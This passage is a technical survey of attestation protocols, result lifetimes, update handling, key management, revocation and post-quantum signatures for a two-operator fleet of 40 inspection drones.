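In SEDA, a captured parent can misreport its children's state because the base relies on the parent's report. *Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation*, a poster by the team behind a later protocol, SANA, calls SEDA's assumption that attackers compromise only software unrealistic for large deployments. In *SANA* (2016), Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues gave each device its own signing key. The devices that relay the reports merge the signatures into an aggregate signature, a short value that anyone can check against the signers' public keys. A relaying drone can still drop a report, but it can't forge one for another drone. In simulation, SANA attested 1,000,000 devices in 2.5 seconds. The two operators could also verify the same report without sharing a secret.

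LISA, a pair of protocols from 2017, came with a scale called Quality of Swarm Attestation, which describes how much the verifier learns. A binary report shows only whether every device is healthy. An intermediate report gives one answer for each group of devices, a list identifies the individual devices, and a full report adds how they are connected. Both versions of LISA produce lists, but in one the devices only relay reports for the verifier to check, while in the other the devices check themselves. *CoRA*, from 2020, starts with a binary answer and locates the faulty device only if that answer is no.

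These protocols work less well for drones when the fleet is moving. Banks and colleagues note that a tree tolerates faults poorly because one broken link cuts off every device below it. They add that a mesh, which gives devices several routes to each other, handles changing connections better.

*PADS* (2018) uses broadcasts instead of a tree. Each device checks itself at times set by a protected clock, then broadcasts a list marking every device it knows about as healthy, compromised or unknown (out of reach). Devices merge their lists whenever they meet. They can code compromised as 0, healthy as 1 and unknown as 2, and keep the lower number for each entry, so either known state replaces unknown, and compromised replaces healthy. The lists gradually become the same, and the base can then collect the result from any device in range. Each entry needs a time limit, or a healthy result from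 before an outage would keep circulating after it.

*SALAD* (Kohnhäuser, Büscher and Katzenbeisser, 2018) is also designed for networks that change and break up. Its devices spread self-checks through the network and authenticate each report with a unique key. Ferro, Bravi and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEHIVE*, object that SALAD needs a separate key for every pair of devices. For 40 drones that means 780 keys, 39 of them on each drone, which is manageable. Their more important objection here is that designs like PADS and SALAD store the expected measurements on the devices, which makes the devices harder to update. Even without tampering, a drone that checks itself against an outdated list will report that an old policy, such as version 6, is healthy.

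SAFEHIVE lets devices join and leave during a check, sets a different schedule for each device, and cuts compromised devices off from the others. In a drone fleet, this isolation should not block collision warnings, because the other drones still have to avoid the isolated one.

### Measuring on a schedule

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, separated measuring from reporting. SEDA, SANA and LISA need the network to stay almost still while every device computes its answer. In ERASMUS, each device measures itself on a schedule and stores the results, and the verifier collects them whenever it can. A record at time *t* contains

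$$M_t = \langle t,\; H(\text{mem}_t),\; \text{MAC}_K(t, H(\text{mem}_t)) \rangle$$

where mem is the device's memory and *K* is a key that only the protected measuring code can use. Malware can delete or reorder the records but cannot forge them, so the verifier treats missing or altered records as a sign of infection. This means that the records can sit in ordinary storage.

A record with an 8-byte time, a 32-byte hash and a 32-byte MAC takes 72 bytes. A drone that measures itself every minute has 20 records after a 20-minute outage, or about 1.4 kB, and only has to send them once the link is back. On a 1 GHz board, collecting stored records took 0.015 milliseconds of the device's time, compared with 286 milliseconds when the device first had to measure 10 MB of memory. The two operators would probably want signatures instead of MACs, in case of a dispute. Carpent and colleagues allow for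 this, though each measurement then takes more computation.

The base can now detect version 6 even if someone loaded it at minute 5 of the outage and removed it at minute 12. It can't stop the drone at minute 5, and it misses version 6 if it is loaded and removed between two measurements. To make such timing harder, the device can choose each interval with a random number generator seeded with its secret key. The device also needs a clock that software can't change. Otherwise, malware could delete an incriminating record, turn the clock back, and have the clean device fill the gap later.

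Measurement can interrupt a control task, so Carpent and colleagues also let a busy device postpone a measurement within a set window. Malware could use this allowance to delay a measurement, so the verifier must judge whether a delay was justified. Carpent and colleagues also suggest staggering the schedule so that only part of a fleet is measuring at any time.

### Forty protocols compared

Ahmadi and colleagues compared the guarantees that 40 collective attestation protocols aim to provide. Some guarantee only that a device reported as healthy was healthy. Stronger ones also guarantee that a device reported as unhealthy was unhealthy. SEDA belongs to the first group because it counts a lost message as a failure. The weaker guarantee is enough to keep unhealthy drones on the ground, but a poor radio link will also ground healthy ones.

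Only 5 of the 40 aim to show that all the devices were healthy at the same moment. In the others, malware can move from a device that is about to be checked to one that has just passed. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* (2025) also warns that if devices are attested at different times, a set of clean reports doesn't show that the whole network was ever secure. ERASMUS's staggered schedule keeps most of the drones responsive by measuring them in turn, but this also lets malware avoid detection by moving between them. The inspection drones' clocks are accurate enough for them to check a quick item at the same time, such as the list of running programs, and stagger the slower hashing of the weights.

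Of the 40 protocols, 27 have no protection against physical attacks. The rest either limit the damage from a captured device with separate keys or hardware secrets, or try to detect its absence. To detect absence, the devices exchange regular "heartbeat" messages, attest often, or keep changing a secret so that an absent device misses the change. A hill may block a drone's link to the base while its neighbours are still in range, so losing contact with every other drone is a much better sign of capture than losing contact with the base.

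The published guarantees also call for some caution, because most of the 40 rest on proof sketches or informal arguments. Ahmadi and colleagues formally checked one protocol, SIMPLE+, with two devices and up to two rounds, and found that it met the weaker guarantee but failed the stronger one.

Newer work covers other kinds of network, but less of it covers aircraft. Shrestha and colleagues describe a protocol for drone swarms that aims to confirm that every drone's configuration is up to date, starting with a local check on each drone. *ESAU* (2026) is for devices that exchange messages through a shared publishing service. Its security definition closely follows SEDA's, with an attacker who alters software and messages. It uses an untrusted cloud server as a proxy verifier, which would be little help to a drone that has lost its link.

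Song and colleagues attest small robots when they join a swarm by carrying the evidence inside EDHOC, a compact key-exchange protocol. The robot lists the types of evidence it can produce in the first message, receives a nonce in the second, and sends the evidence in the third, so attestation needs no extra round trip. They expect a robot to do this only a handful of times in its life. A drone would therefore be attested when it joins the fleet at the launch pad, but not during the 45 minutes afterwards.

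### How long a result should last

A drone that has lost contact can't obtain a new attestation result, so someone has to decide how long the old one stays valid. Suppose the base renews each drone's result every minute while the link works, and only after a new measurement. The table shows three possible lifetimes.

| Lifetime | Healthy drone in a 20-minute outage | Healthy drone with no renewal after take-off | Drone that turns bad just after a renewal, then stays silent |
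|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Loses its valid result halfway through | Loses it with 35 minutes left to fly | Trusted for up to 10 minutes |
| 25 minutes | Keeps it | Loses it with 20 minutes left | Trusted for up to 25 minutes, longer than a normal outage |
| 60 minutes | Keeps it | Keeps it | Trusted until it lands, and perhaps for another take-off |

With the 10-minute lifetime, ordinary outages would send healthy drones home, and the crew would soon look for a way to turn the rule off. With the 60-minute lifetime, expiry never affects a mission, so the launch check would in effect be the only one. A result issued at take-off would also stay valid for 15 minutes after landing. If the launch system accepted old results, someone could change the software on the ground and launch again in that time.

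The 25-minute lifetime is the best of the three for these drones. In general, the lifetime should be at least the longest ordinary outage plus the renewal interval and a small margin, here 20 + 1 + 4 minutes. It should run from the measurement, not the signature. The lifetime also limits how long a drone can remain trusted after the authorising body has withdrawn its version or revoked its key, because the drone can't receive that news during an outage.

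The timer that enforces the lifetime should run outside the main computer, for example on the flight controller, because altered software on the main computer could ignore the expiry time.

### When the result expires

The operators have five main choices for a drone whose result has run out.

| Response | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The drone completes its mission | An attacker only has to keep it silent |
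| Reduce authority | It slows down and keeps well away from people, and other drones stop relying on its data | The doubtful software is still steering, so another component has to enforce the limits |
| Fall back | A simple, verified controller takes over | It can't inspect anything and may handle obstacles badly |
| Return | The drone flies back to base | The doubtful software may be flying it the whole way |
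| Stop | The drone lands or hovers | It may be above a road or water, or run out of battery |

*Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, recommends that a simple, deterministic system supervise the complex one. It also describes a fallback that went wrong at a 500-drone show in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault interrupted the show, as many as 440 drones tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost. An expiry rule for attestation results could trigger the same kind of mass landing if all the results expired together, although attestation had nothing to do with the Melbourne fault.

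For the inspection drones, a staged response is probably best. When the result expires, the flight controller reduces the drone's speed and keeps it inside a smaller area. If no new result arrives within five minutes, the simple controller takes over and flies the drone home by a route the crew checked beforehand. The drone lands early only if its battery is low, and only at a listed site. The crew should also plan different heights and return times so that 40 drones don't arrive at the same spot at once.

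These stages are for silence. After a failed measurement, the simple controller should still take over at once.

Other platforms need a different order. A driverless lorry can stop, though it should preferably not do so in a tunnel. The system that holds a software agent's credentials can usually stop the agent safely by withdrawing them, although this may leave a transaction half finished.

### Jamming and deliberate silence

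An attacker can exploit any rule for handling a silent drone. A strict rule lets someone with a jammer disable the whole fleet without breaking any cryptography. If drones had to return after 10 minutes without a new result, 10 minutes of jamming would end every inspection. Under a lax rule, an attacker who has taken over one drone can switch off its radio and keep flying it unchecked. The base can't tell these attacks apart, since it sees only silence in both. Asokan and colleagues exclude this problem from SEDA's main attacker model, on the grounds that an attacker usually wants to stay hidden.

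The staged response reduces what either attacker gains. A jammer can slow the fleet after 25 minutes and send it home after 30, but can't make the drones crash. An attacker on board has at most 30 minutes before the simple controller takes over, provided the flight controller is intact. Scheduled self-measurement makes deliberate silence less useful, because the drone has to produce its records when it comes back, but it doesn't help against an attacker who never intends to bring the drone back.

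Comparing a drone with its neighbours can help tell the two cases apart. If 12 drones in one valley go silent together, terrain or jamming is the likely cause. If one goes silent while its neighbours still have good links, the crew should look at that drone first. An attacker could jam the whole valley to hide one hijacked drone, so the crew should use this comparison to guide their search, not to extend any drone's attestation result.

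An attacker can also disrupt attestation by sending messages instead of blocking them. *CoRA* warns that false data injected into a combined report can trigger verification indefinitely, and argues that a protocol must be able to trace where the data came from. An attacker could also send false requests. If a drone hashed all its weights for anyone who asked, each short message could keep its processor busy for 4.3 seconds. The drone should check that a request is new and comes from the base before hashing. Scheduled self-measurement avoids this risk because no request triggers the hashing.

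### Updating part of the fleet

An update leaves the fleet with mixed versions for a while. Suppose the authorising body approves version 8, an ordinary improvement, while 15 drones are flying with version 7. The radio is far too slow to send them 2 GiB of weights, so they'll keep using version 7 until they land, which may be 45 minutes later. Even if a drone already had the new weights in storage, switching to them in mid-air would be risky because the new version might fail to start.

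A small change to the rule set, such as a new no-fly zone, is more practical in flight because the file is only a few kilobytes and waiting could be dangerous. But the old weights with a new rule set are a new policy version, so the authorising body has to test and sign that combination first. The drone should attest again immediately after the change. Carpent and colleagues say scheduled measurements are not enough at such moments and the verifier needs one on demand.

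Two authorised versions may still be unsafe together. For example, version 7 might report height above the take-off point while version 8 reports height above sea level. Each would fly well alone, and both would pass attestation, but a drone with version 8 could misjudge how far below it a drone with version 7 is. The authorising body therefore has to test pairs as well as single versions, and put the permitted combinations in the manifest:

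| Pair | What they may do together |
|---|---|
| 7 and 7, or 8 and 8 | Everything the manifest allows |
| 7 and 8 | Share the items tested for both, and keep a wider distance |
| 6 and any other | Avoid collisions only |
| Unknown or expired, and any other | Treat each other as obstacles |

Two authorised versions give one mixed pair to test, three give three pairs, and five give ten, so it helps to finish one update before starting the next.

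When two drones meet out of range of the base, each presents its attestation result and signed manifest. Version 7's manifest can't list version 8, because the authorising body signed it before version 8 existed. The drones should therefore check the newer manifest's signature and then follow that manifest. If the table doesn't list their pair of versions, they should use its most restrictive row. A drone running version 7 can follow this rule only if version 7 already includes it, so the authorising body has to plan for mixed fleets before the first update.

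Drones can reasonably vote on what another drone is running. In SADAN, a protocol that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed, a device can accuse another, and a jury of devices then attests the accused. If the accused is healthy, the accuser has to be attested in the next round. But drones shouldn't vote on which versions are authorised, because at the start of an update most of the fleet has the old version and could outvote the drones that have the new one. An attacker who captured enough drones could also approve any version. When the drones can't reach the base, they should apply the last signed rules they received until their attestation results expire.

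## Issuing, replacing and revoking keys

Every check described so far relies on private keys staying secret. The two operators therefore need to know which keys exist, who holds each one, and how to replace a key after a theft, a repair or a change of owner.

| Key | Who holds it, and where | How long it lasts | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer root | The chip maker, offline in dedicated security hardware | Often decades | Certify fake chips as genuine |
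| Device identity | One drone's security chip | The life of the chip | Enrol another machine as that drone |
| Attestation key | The same chip | About a year | Forge that drone's evidence |
| Release-signing key | The authorising body, in an offline signing device | A year or two | Authorise any policy for the whole fleet |
| Verifier's key | The server at base | Weeks or months | Sign a pass for any drone |
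| Session key | One drone and the server, in protected memory | One connection | Read and alter that connection's messages |
| Group key | Every drone in the fleet | One mission | Read group messages and pose as any member |

The lifetimes are reasonable for the inspection drones, but on some hardware the owner cannot choose them. For example, Spina and colleagues note that the makers of server-class processors fuse the attestation key into the silicon.

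The release-signing key and the verifier's key need the most protection because each affects all 40 drones. The release-signing key is used a few times a year, so it can stay in a safe, but the verifier's key has to be online all day. In the framework by Spina and colleagues, the program that publishes verdicts creates a new signing key inside its TEE at every start, which leaves no backup to steal, and puts a hash of the public key in its evidence. But a remote charging station that stored the verifier's old public key would reject every result after a restart. The operators can avoid this by having an offline key certify each new verifier's key and having the drone carry that certificate to the station.

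### Why each key needs one purpose

Suppose an engineer at the authorising body uses the same key to sign releases and to log in to a maintenance website. The engineer approves a release by signing the manifest's 32-byte hash, and logs in by signing 32 random bytes sent by the website. An attacker who controls the website sends the hash of a malicious manifest instead. The engineer logs in as usual, which gives the attacker a valid release signature for that manifest.

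Separate keys prevent this. Including a label in everything a key signs also helps, because a login signature then fails when a drone checks it as a release. ML-DSA, the scheme in the *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* from NIST, the US standards agency, has a field of up to 255 bytes that can hold such a label.

Keys for different purposes also need different care. The authorising body should back up the key that encrypts the weights, because losing it could make them unreadable. Backing up a signing key, however, only creates another copy that could be stolen. If one key is used for two purposes, revoking it stops both uses.

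### The keys in one drone's life

At the factory, the security chip should create its own identity key pair so that the private key never leaves the chip. If the chip maker generates keys on a factory computer and copies them into the chips, an intruder on that computer can steal thousands at once. The chip maker certifies the public key. The drone maker records which chip and flight controller went into which airframe, and installs the public keys that the drone will use to check manifests.

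The operator then enrols the drone. The chip creates an attestation key, and the server must confirm that this key is in the same chip as the certified identity key. With a TPM, the server encrypts a random secret for the identity key and names the attestation key in the same package. The chip releases the secret only if it holds the named key. If the drone returns the right secret, the server adds the attestation key to its list and issues an operating certificate, which other drones and charging stations accept.

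*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar American design for certifying the safety messages that road vehicles broadcast to each other. Each vehicle has an enrolment certificate, which the ITS Joint Program Office's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* compares to a passport because the vehicle uses it to request other certificates. USDOT's *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* lists enrolment among the main challenges, since somebody has to establish that each device is entitled to its certificates. For the drones, somebody has to inspect the aircraft, because a genuine chip on a workbench would pass the cryptographic test.

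Some fleets have to enrol long before they fly. Lassfolk and Kari (2025), in *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms*, propose loading credentials at a depot so that drones from different countries can later recognise each other without asking a third party. They warn that equipment may be stored there for a long time, so the issuer's key has to remain secure throughout. The inspection drones, by contrast, fly often enough to get a new operating certificate before each take-off.

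Rotation, the planned replacement of a key, is easiest while the old key still works. The chip creates a new attestation key and signs its public half with the old key, and the server accepts both keys for a day before removing the old one. If the old key may have leaked, its signature proves nothing about the new key, so the drone has to enrol again.

Repairs are a common source of mistakes. When a workshop replaces drone 12's main board, the drone gets a new chip with a new identity, and the server rejects it. If the technician only adds the new key, the old board's key remains valid, and anyone who powers up that board can answer challenges as drone 12. The operator should revoke the old board's keys before enrolling the new board, and update the record that links the flight controller to the drone.

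An operator selling a drone revokes the drone's certificates and erases the attestation key, the sealed key to the weights and any network passwords. The buyer enrols the drone with a new attestation key. The identity key usually stays in the chip, so the seller could recognise the drone if it saw that key again.

After a drone is captured, its operators revoke all its certificates and change every key it shared with other drones. If they recover the drone, they should replace its security chip before it rejoins the fleet, or scrap it, because the captor may have copied its keys. When operators retire a drone, they should erase and revoke its keys but keep the public keys and certificates on file, so that its old reports can still be checked in a dispute.

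### Two signatures out of three

A single release-signing key can be stolen or lost, and protecting against one risk tends to increase the other. Extra copies make loss less likely but theft easier. The usual answer is to require a threshold number of signatures. Three officers of the authorising body each hold their own key, and a drone accepts a manifest only if at least two of them have signed it.

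If each key has an independent chance *p* of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

The same formula gives the chance of losing two keys. With *p* at 2% for both theft and loss, the options compare as follows:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 2% | 2% |
| One of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
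| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Three of three | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

These figures hold only if the keys are independent. Three keys kept in one safe, or on three signing devices of the same faulty model, are little better than one. The officers' checks also have to be independent, so each officer should compute the manifest's hash on a separate machine. If all three read the hash from the same screen, an intruder on that computer can show them the hash of a malicious manifest and collect three genuine signatures.

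The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for protecting software updates, requires support for this kind of threshold. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide from the device-software company Foundries.io, describes a setup that requires two signatures for production releases and one for test builds. A signed file on the device specifies the required number. If someone put the test version of that file on a working drone, one signature would be enough to change the drone's policy. The drone should therefore measure this file along with its software.

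### Recovering from a stolen key

The release-signing keys need replacing from time to time, and the drones need a way to verify the new ones. In TUF, the owners use a second set of keys, the root keys, to sign a numbered list of the current working keys. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* explains that the owners keep the root keys far apart and bring them together only to sign a new list. If one root key is lost, the owners can use the remaining ones to sign a list that replaces it.

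With a two-of-three threshold, a thief with one release-signing key can't approve anything. The authorising body issues a new list without that key, and the drones can keep flying.

The theft of two release-signing keys is an emergency because the thief can approve any policy. The operators should ground the fleet, install a new key list and reload version 7 under a manifest signed with the new keys. They can't rely on the date in a manifest signed with the old keys, because the thief can write any date.

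The thief could also do lasting damage through the counter that blocks rollback. A malicious manifest numbered 4,000,000,000 would raise the counter of every drone that ran it, and those drones would then refuse the genuine version 8. To prevent this, drones should compare key list numbers first and manifest numbers second. A manifest under key list 3 then counts as newer than any under key list 2, whatever number the thief chose.

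Two stolen root keys are worse, because the thief can then sign a key list too, and the drones can't tell it from a genuine one. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, write that recovery from a stolen firmware-signing key often means updating the firmware with a new public key, and that secure boot should support this. But if the stolen key is the only one that can authorise the update, the thief can send an update as well, and each drone will trust the new key in whichever arrives first.

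The drone maker can prepare for this by installing the public half of a spare root key on each drone. The private half is kept in another building and is used only in the emergency. Without the spare, a technician has to visit every drone and install the new root through a physical port, which takes a little over 13 hours for 40 drones at 20 minutes each. A car maker can't do that for millions of vehicles. Uptane, a standard for securing vehicle updates, lists faster and easier recovery among its aims.

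Brecht and colleagues distribute the power to replace a root differently, among several "electors" that sign ballots to endorse or remove a root authority or another elector. Every vehicle receives the ballots, so the system can drop a compromised root without recalling any cars. The vehicles have to trust the first electors from the start, so someone who captured enough of those electors could still install a false root.

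The operators can't replace the chip maker's root key. Asad and colleagues say that users of AMD's server TEE exchange trust in many parties for concentrated trust in AMD, including its handling of the root keys. If a chip maker's root key leaked, the operators could keep using their 40 drones, because the server keeps its own list of each drone's public key. They would have to stop enrolling new drones until the maker had a new root key.

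### Revocation without a network

Revoking a key at base takes seconds. The difficulty is telling drones that can't hear the base.

| Method | What a drone needs | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | The latest signed list | It identifies exactly which keys to reject | A drone out of contact keeps using the old list |
| Short-lived certificates | A correct clock | They expire without any message | Healthy drones lose theirs in a long outage |
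| Peer-spread notices | A meeting with any informed drone | They can reach drones that the base can't | An isolated drone hears nothing |
| Group rekeying | A new group key | It shuts the captured drone out of later group messages | A healthy drone that misses the new key is shut out too |

*A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) contrasts the American and European systems for cars. The American system sends out revocation lists. In the European system, the issuer refuses to renew a blocked vehicle's certificates, so the vehicle can keep using its existing ones until they expire. This method needs no message to other cars, but it works slowly unless the certificates are short-lived.

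Spina and colleagues recommend that a software credential last at most two to three times the attestation interval. For drones that renew every minute, the limit would be three minutes, so a 20-minute outage would invalidate the credentials of healthy aircraft. The framework allows longer lifetimes if the owner documents the extra exposure and compensates with closer monitoring or faster revocation. A 25-minute operating certificate, matching the lifetime of the attestation result, is a reasonable compromise for these drones.

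Passing notices from drone to drone takes little bandwidth in a fleet this small. The base signs a notice of perhaps 100 bytes, and each drone passes it to every drone it meets. Numbering the notices lets two drones compare their latest numbers and share any notices that either has missed. A captured drone can withhold the notice about itself, but it can't alter it.

Group rekeying replaces a key that all the drones share. If drone 12 is captured, the base can't send the new group key encrypted under the old one, because the captor could read it. The simplest method is to encrypt the new key separately for each of the other 39 drones. A key tree needs fewer messages. Each drone is a leaf of the tree and holds its own key and the keys on its path to the top. To remove a drone, the base replaces only the keys on that drone's path, which takes at most 11 encrypted keys in a tree with room for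 64 drones.

Replacing the group key excludes a captor only from drones that have received the new key. An uncaptured drone that missed the new key because it was behind a hill still has the old one, so it can't read the group's new messages but will accept messages from the captor. The old key therefore also needs an expiry time.

### How long a captured key stays useful

Let *D* be the time from capture until the operators detect it and revoke the key, *N* the further time until the last drone receives the notice, and *C* the life left in the captured drone's certificate at the moment of detection. After detection the base refuses to renew the certificate. Other drones stop accepting it when the notice arrives or the certificate expires, whichever comes first, so the worst-case exposure is

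$$E = D + \min(N, C)$$

The inspection drones are normally silent for up to 20 minutes, so a captor may have that long before anyone becomes suspicious. Another drone may lose contact just before the base sends the notice, so *N* is also 20 minutes.

| Case | *D* | *N* | *C* | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone goes silent, 25-minute certificate | 20 min | 20 min | 5 min | 25 min |
| Drone goes silent, one-day certificate | 20 min | 20 min | 23 h 40 min | 40 min |
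| Same one-day certificate, but someone jams the notice | 20 min | Never arrives | 23 h 40 min | 24 h |
| Captor extracts the keys and keeps renewing a 25-minute certificate | 45 min | 20 min | 25 min | 65 min |

In an ordinary outage, the short certificate saves only 15 minutes. It helps most when someone jams the notice, because the exposure stays at 25 minutes instead of rising to a day.

In the last row, the captor restores contact before anyone is suspicious, and the crew realises something is wrong only when the drone fails to land. Most of the exposure is now the time taken to detect the capture, so faster detection would help more than faster notices. If neighbouring drones detect a missing heartbeat and alert the base within two minutes, the exposure falls to 22 minutes in every row except the one with jamming.

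All of this assumes that the other drones' clocks are right. An attacker who set one back with false GPS signals could make an expired certificate look valid.

### Certificates for 300 million vehicles

The system that Brecht and colleagues describe would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles at full capacity, or 1,000 per vehicle. The largest existing system they knew of, the payment-card industry's, issued fewer than 10 billion a year. The 300 billion is a design figure, but USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet* says several commercial versions now serve real deployments.

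Each car needs many certificates because it keeps changing them to avoid tracking, so an ordinary revocation list would need up to 1,000 entries to block one car for a year. Brecht and colleagues avoid this with linkage values, which are numbers inside the certificates that look unrelated until the system revokes the car. The list then includes a pair of previously secret seeds for that car, which other vehicles use to calculate the linkage values of all its later certificates. The calculation can't be run backwards, so the car's earlier journeys stay private.

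Even so, the lists can outgrow a vehicle's memory. The design requires every device to store at least 10,000 entries, enough to revoke one vehicle in 30,000. A device that can hold only that many keeps the most serious ones. A fleet of 40 drones will never have lists that long, but it does have to distribute them, a problem the 2022 survey describes as still open for cars.

### False revocation notices

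Someone who can issue revocation notices can ground the fleet. Brecht and colleagues list widespread illegitimate revocation as a possible result of hacking their system. They concluded that it posed no direct risk to life, because the safety messages only trigger warnings to drivers, and a car without warnings is no more dangerous than before. That reasoning doesn't apply to drones that use each other's reported positions to keep apart, or that respond to revocation by landing wherever they are.

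A dedicated key should sign revocation and suspension notices, so that an intruder who steals the verifier's key can't also revoke drones. One signature could be enough to suspend a single drone for an hour, but a permanent revocation, or the suspension of more than three drones at once, should need two. Operators shouldn't cap the number of revocations, because a real compromise might affect the entire fleet. A revoked drone should follow the staged return already planned for expired results, and the other drones should keep avoiding it as an obstacle.

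Drones can report suspicious neighbours, but a report shouldn't revoke anything by itself, because a captor could then use one stolen drone to remove healthy ones. Brecht and colleagues send such reports to a central authority, which decides whether to revoke. In 2018 they were still working on how the authority should judge the reports, and USDOT's training module also lists choosing which devices to revoke as a main challenge.

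Lassfolk and Kari find that a blacklist is easy to add to their design, but that deciding who may put a drone on it during a coalition mission is harder. They leave that question to future research, so the two operators should agree on an answer before the first flight.

### Keys that let observers track a drone

A permanent public key works like a number plate that a radio receiver can read. If drone 12 presents the same certificate at client A's site on Monday and client B's on Tuesday, anyone who recorded both visits can tell that the same aircraft made both. A competitor could use this to identify the operator's customers.

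To make tracking harder, cars change certificates often, for example every five minutes. At that rate, each drone would need nine certificates for a 45-minute flight, and the fleet would need 360. The issuer could still link a vehicle's certificates, so the American design divides the work among separate organisations, at least two of which would have to collude to track a car.

Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which the Trusted Computing Group adopted for TPMs, hides the drone's identity even from the issuer. It works in two stages:

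1. In the join stage, the chip creates a secret number *f*. The issuer checks that the chip is genuine and gives it a credential for *f* without learning *f* itself.
2. In the signing stage, the chip signs its attestation key or a message, and adds a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid credential. The verifier learns that a member of the group signed, but not which one.

A verifier may need to recognise a returning drone without learning its identity. In that case the chip also includes a pseudonym,

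$$P = H(\text{site name})^f$$

where *H* turns the site's name into an element of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover *f* from *P*. The same drone always has the same pseudonym at one site, but its pseudonyms at two sites look unrelated.

DAA makes revocation harder because no certificate number identifies the drone. If someone has published a stolen *f*, each verifier can calculate the pseudonym that *f* would produce and reject any match. But a captor who keeps the chip and uses it normally never reveals *f*. Some versions of DAA handle this by listing signatures from the captured drone and making every other drone prove that it didn't produce them. That proof gets longer as the list grows. The alternative is to create a new group and have the other 39 drones join again, which they can't do while out of contact.

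DAA is the wrong tool for the launch decision, because the server has to identify the drone it is clearing. It might suit a client's charging station that only needs to confirm that a healthy member of the fleet has arrived. Even there, it may provide little anonymity. A group of 40 is small, and if three drones report version 6 while the rest report version 7, a version 6 report narrows the choice to three. DAA also can't hide a serial number that the law requires the drone to broadcast, or the small quirks of its radio transmitter.

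### Signatures that a quantum computer can't forge

Most current attestation hardware signs with elliptic-curve keys. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key and then forge evidence or releases. No such computer exists yet, but a drone bought today may still be in service when one is built. In August 2024, NIST published the ML-DSA signature standard as a replacement believed to resist such attacks.

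Its main drawback for a drone fleet is size. An elliptic-curve signature in the ECDSA standard consists of two numbers, each as long as the key, so it takes 64 bytes with a 256-bit curve and 96 with the 384-bit curve that AMD uses for attestation. NIST's standard gives the ML-DSA sizes, and D'Onghia and Lioy give those of FN-DSA, a related scheme. The last two columns assume one signature from each of 40 drones, all in direct range of the base on the 250-kilobit-per-second channel.

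| Scheme | One signature | 40 signatures | Radio time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 256-bit | 64 bytes | 2.6 kB | 0.08 s |
| ECDSA, 384-bit | 96 bytes | 3.8 kB | 0.12 s |
| FN-DSA-512 | 666 bytes | 26.6 kB | 0.9 s |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 96.8 kB | 3.1 s |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 132.4 kB | 4.2 s |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 185.1 kB | 5.9 s |

If each platform reports every 30 seconds, ML-DSA-65 signatures would take up 14% of the channel without relaying. In the binary tree of drones, where the reports travel 183 hops in total, sending the signatures alone would take 19 seconds per round. In a line along a pipeline, with 820 hops, it would take 87 seconds, so each round would still be running when the next two were due.

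Certificates add to the load because each contains a public key and a signature, which together take up 5.3 kB with ML-DSA-65. The base should store the certificates before take-off. The drones could also authenticate routine reports with a session key and sign a running hash of them every ten minutes, so that a third party could still check the reports afterwards.

D'Onghia and Lioy consider FN-DSA the best choice for attestation because it is fast and compact, but they note that NIST had not yet published the FN-DSA standard and that the scheme needs floating-point hardware, which some small processors lack. For firmware they prefer hash-based signatures, whose security rests on well-studied hash functions. Two of these schemes, XMSS and LMS, use up part of the private key with every signature. If an officer restored a signing device from an old backup, the device could use the same part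 of the key twice, which could let an attacker forge a signature.

The operators can't upgrade everything at once. Spina and colleagues call the chip's own attestation signature "hardware-locked" because only the manufacturer can change it. The authorising body controls its own release signatures and should change those first. A forged release would endanger every drone that still accepts the old scheme, and some drones may hold the old public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. Attestation evidence is less urgent because the server checks it within seconds. Old reports could still matter in a dispute, however, and a future forger could produce one with any date. Publicly logging each report's hash when the report is made would expose such a forgery, as long as the log doesn't depend on elliptic curves.

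## Sharing trust between manufacturers, operators and inspectors

If one company owned all 40 drones, an error in its verifier would be a fault to repair. When two operators compete for contracts, the error might be deliberate, and the operator that runs the verifier may have a reason to leave it uncorrected. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a similar change for software agents, from singular governance, where one organisation has power over every agent in the system, to federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules and each gives up power over the whole. The drone operators' arrangement is federated, since neither can inspect or correct the other's aircraft without the other's cooperation.

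### Who controls each part

A supplier can describe an attestation scheme in detail without mentioning who controls it, so buyers and inspectors should ask who sets the reference values, who runs the verifier, whose hardware root of trust the parties accept, and who can withdraw approval. The last two columns list suggested answers for the drones.

| Question | What a dishonest holder of this power could do | Between the two operators | With an outside regulator |
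|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reference values? | Approve a policy that the others would reject | An authorising body whose approvals need a signature from each operator | The same body, which registers each manifest with the regulator before the first flight |
| Who runs the verifier? | Pass its own drones whatever they run | Each operator runs one, and take-off needs a pass from both | The regulator rechecks stored evidence and challenges drones itself during visits |
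| Whose hardware root counts? | Certify a false chip as genuine | A chip maker that neither operator controls, plus a list of 40 keys that both have signed | Any maker on a published list |
| Who can withdraw approval? | Keep a flawed version flying, or ground a rival | Either can suspend a version for a day; a permanent withdrawal needs both | The regulator, by an order that binds both operators |

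Requiring two signatures out of three protects the authorising body against the theft of one key, but not against an operator that employs two of the three officers. The rule should name the organisations that must sign as well as the number of signatures. Each named organisation can then block an update, so they should agree beforehand on a test laboratory to settle disputes.

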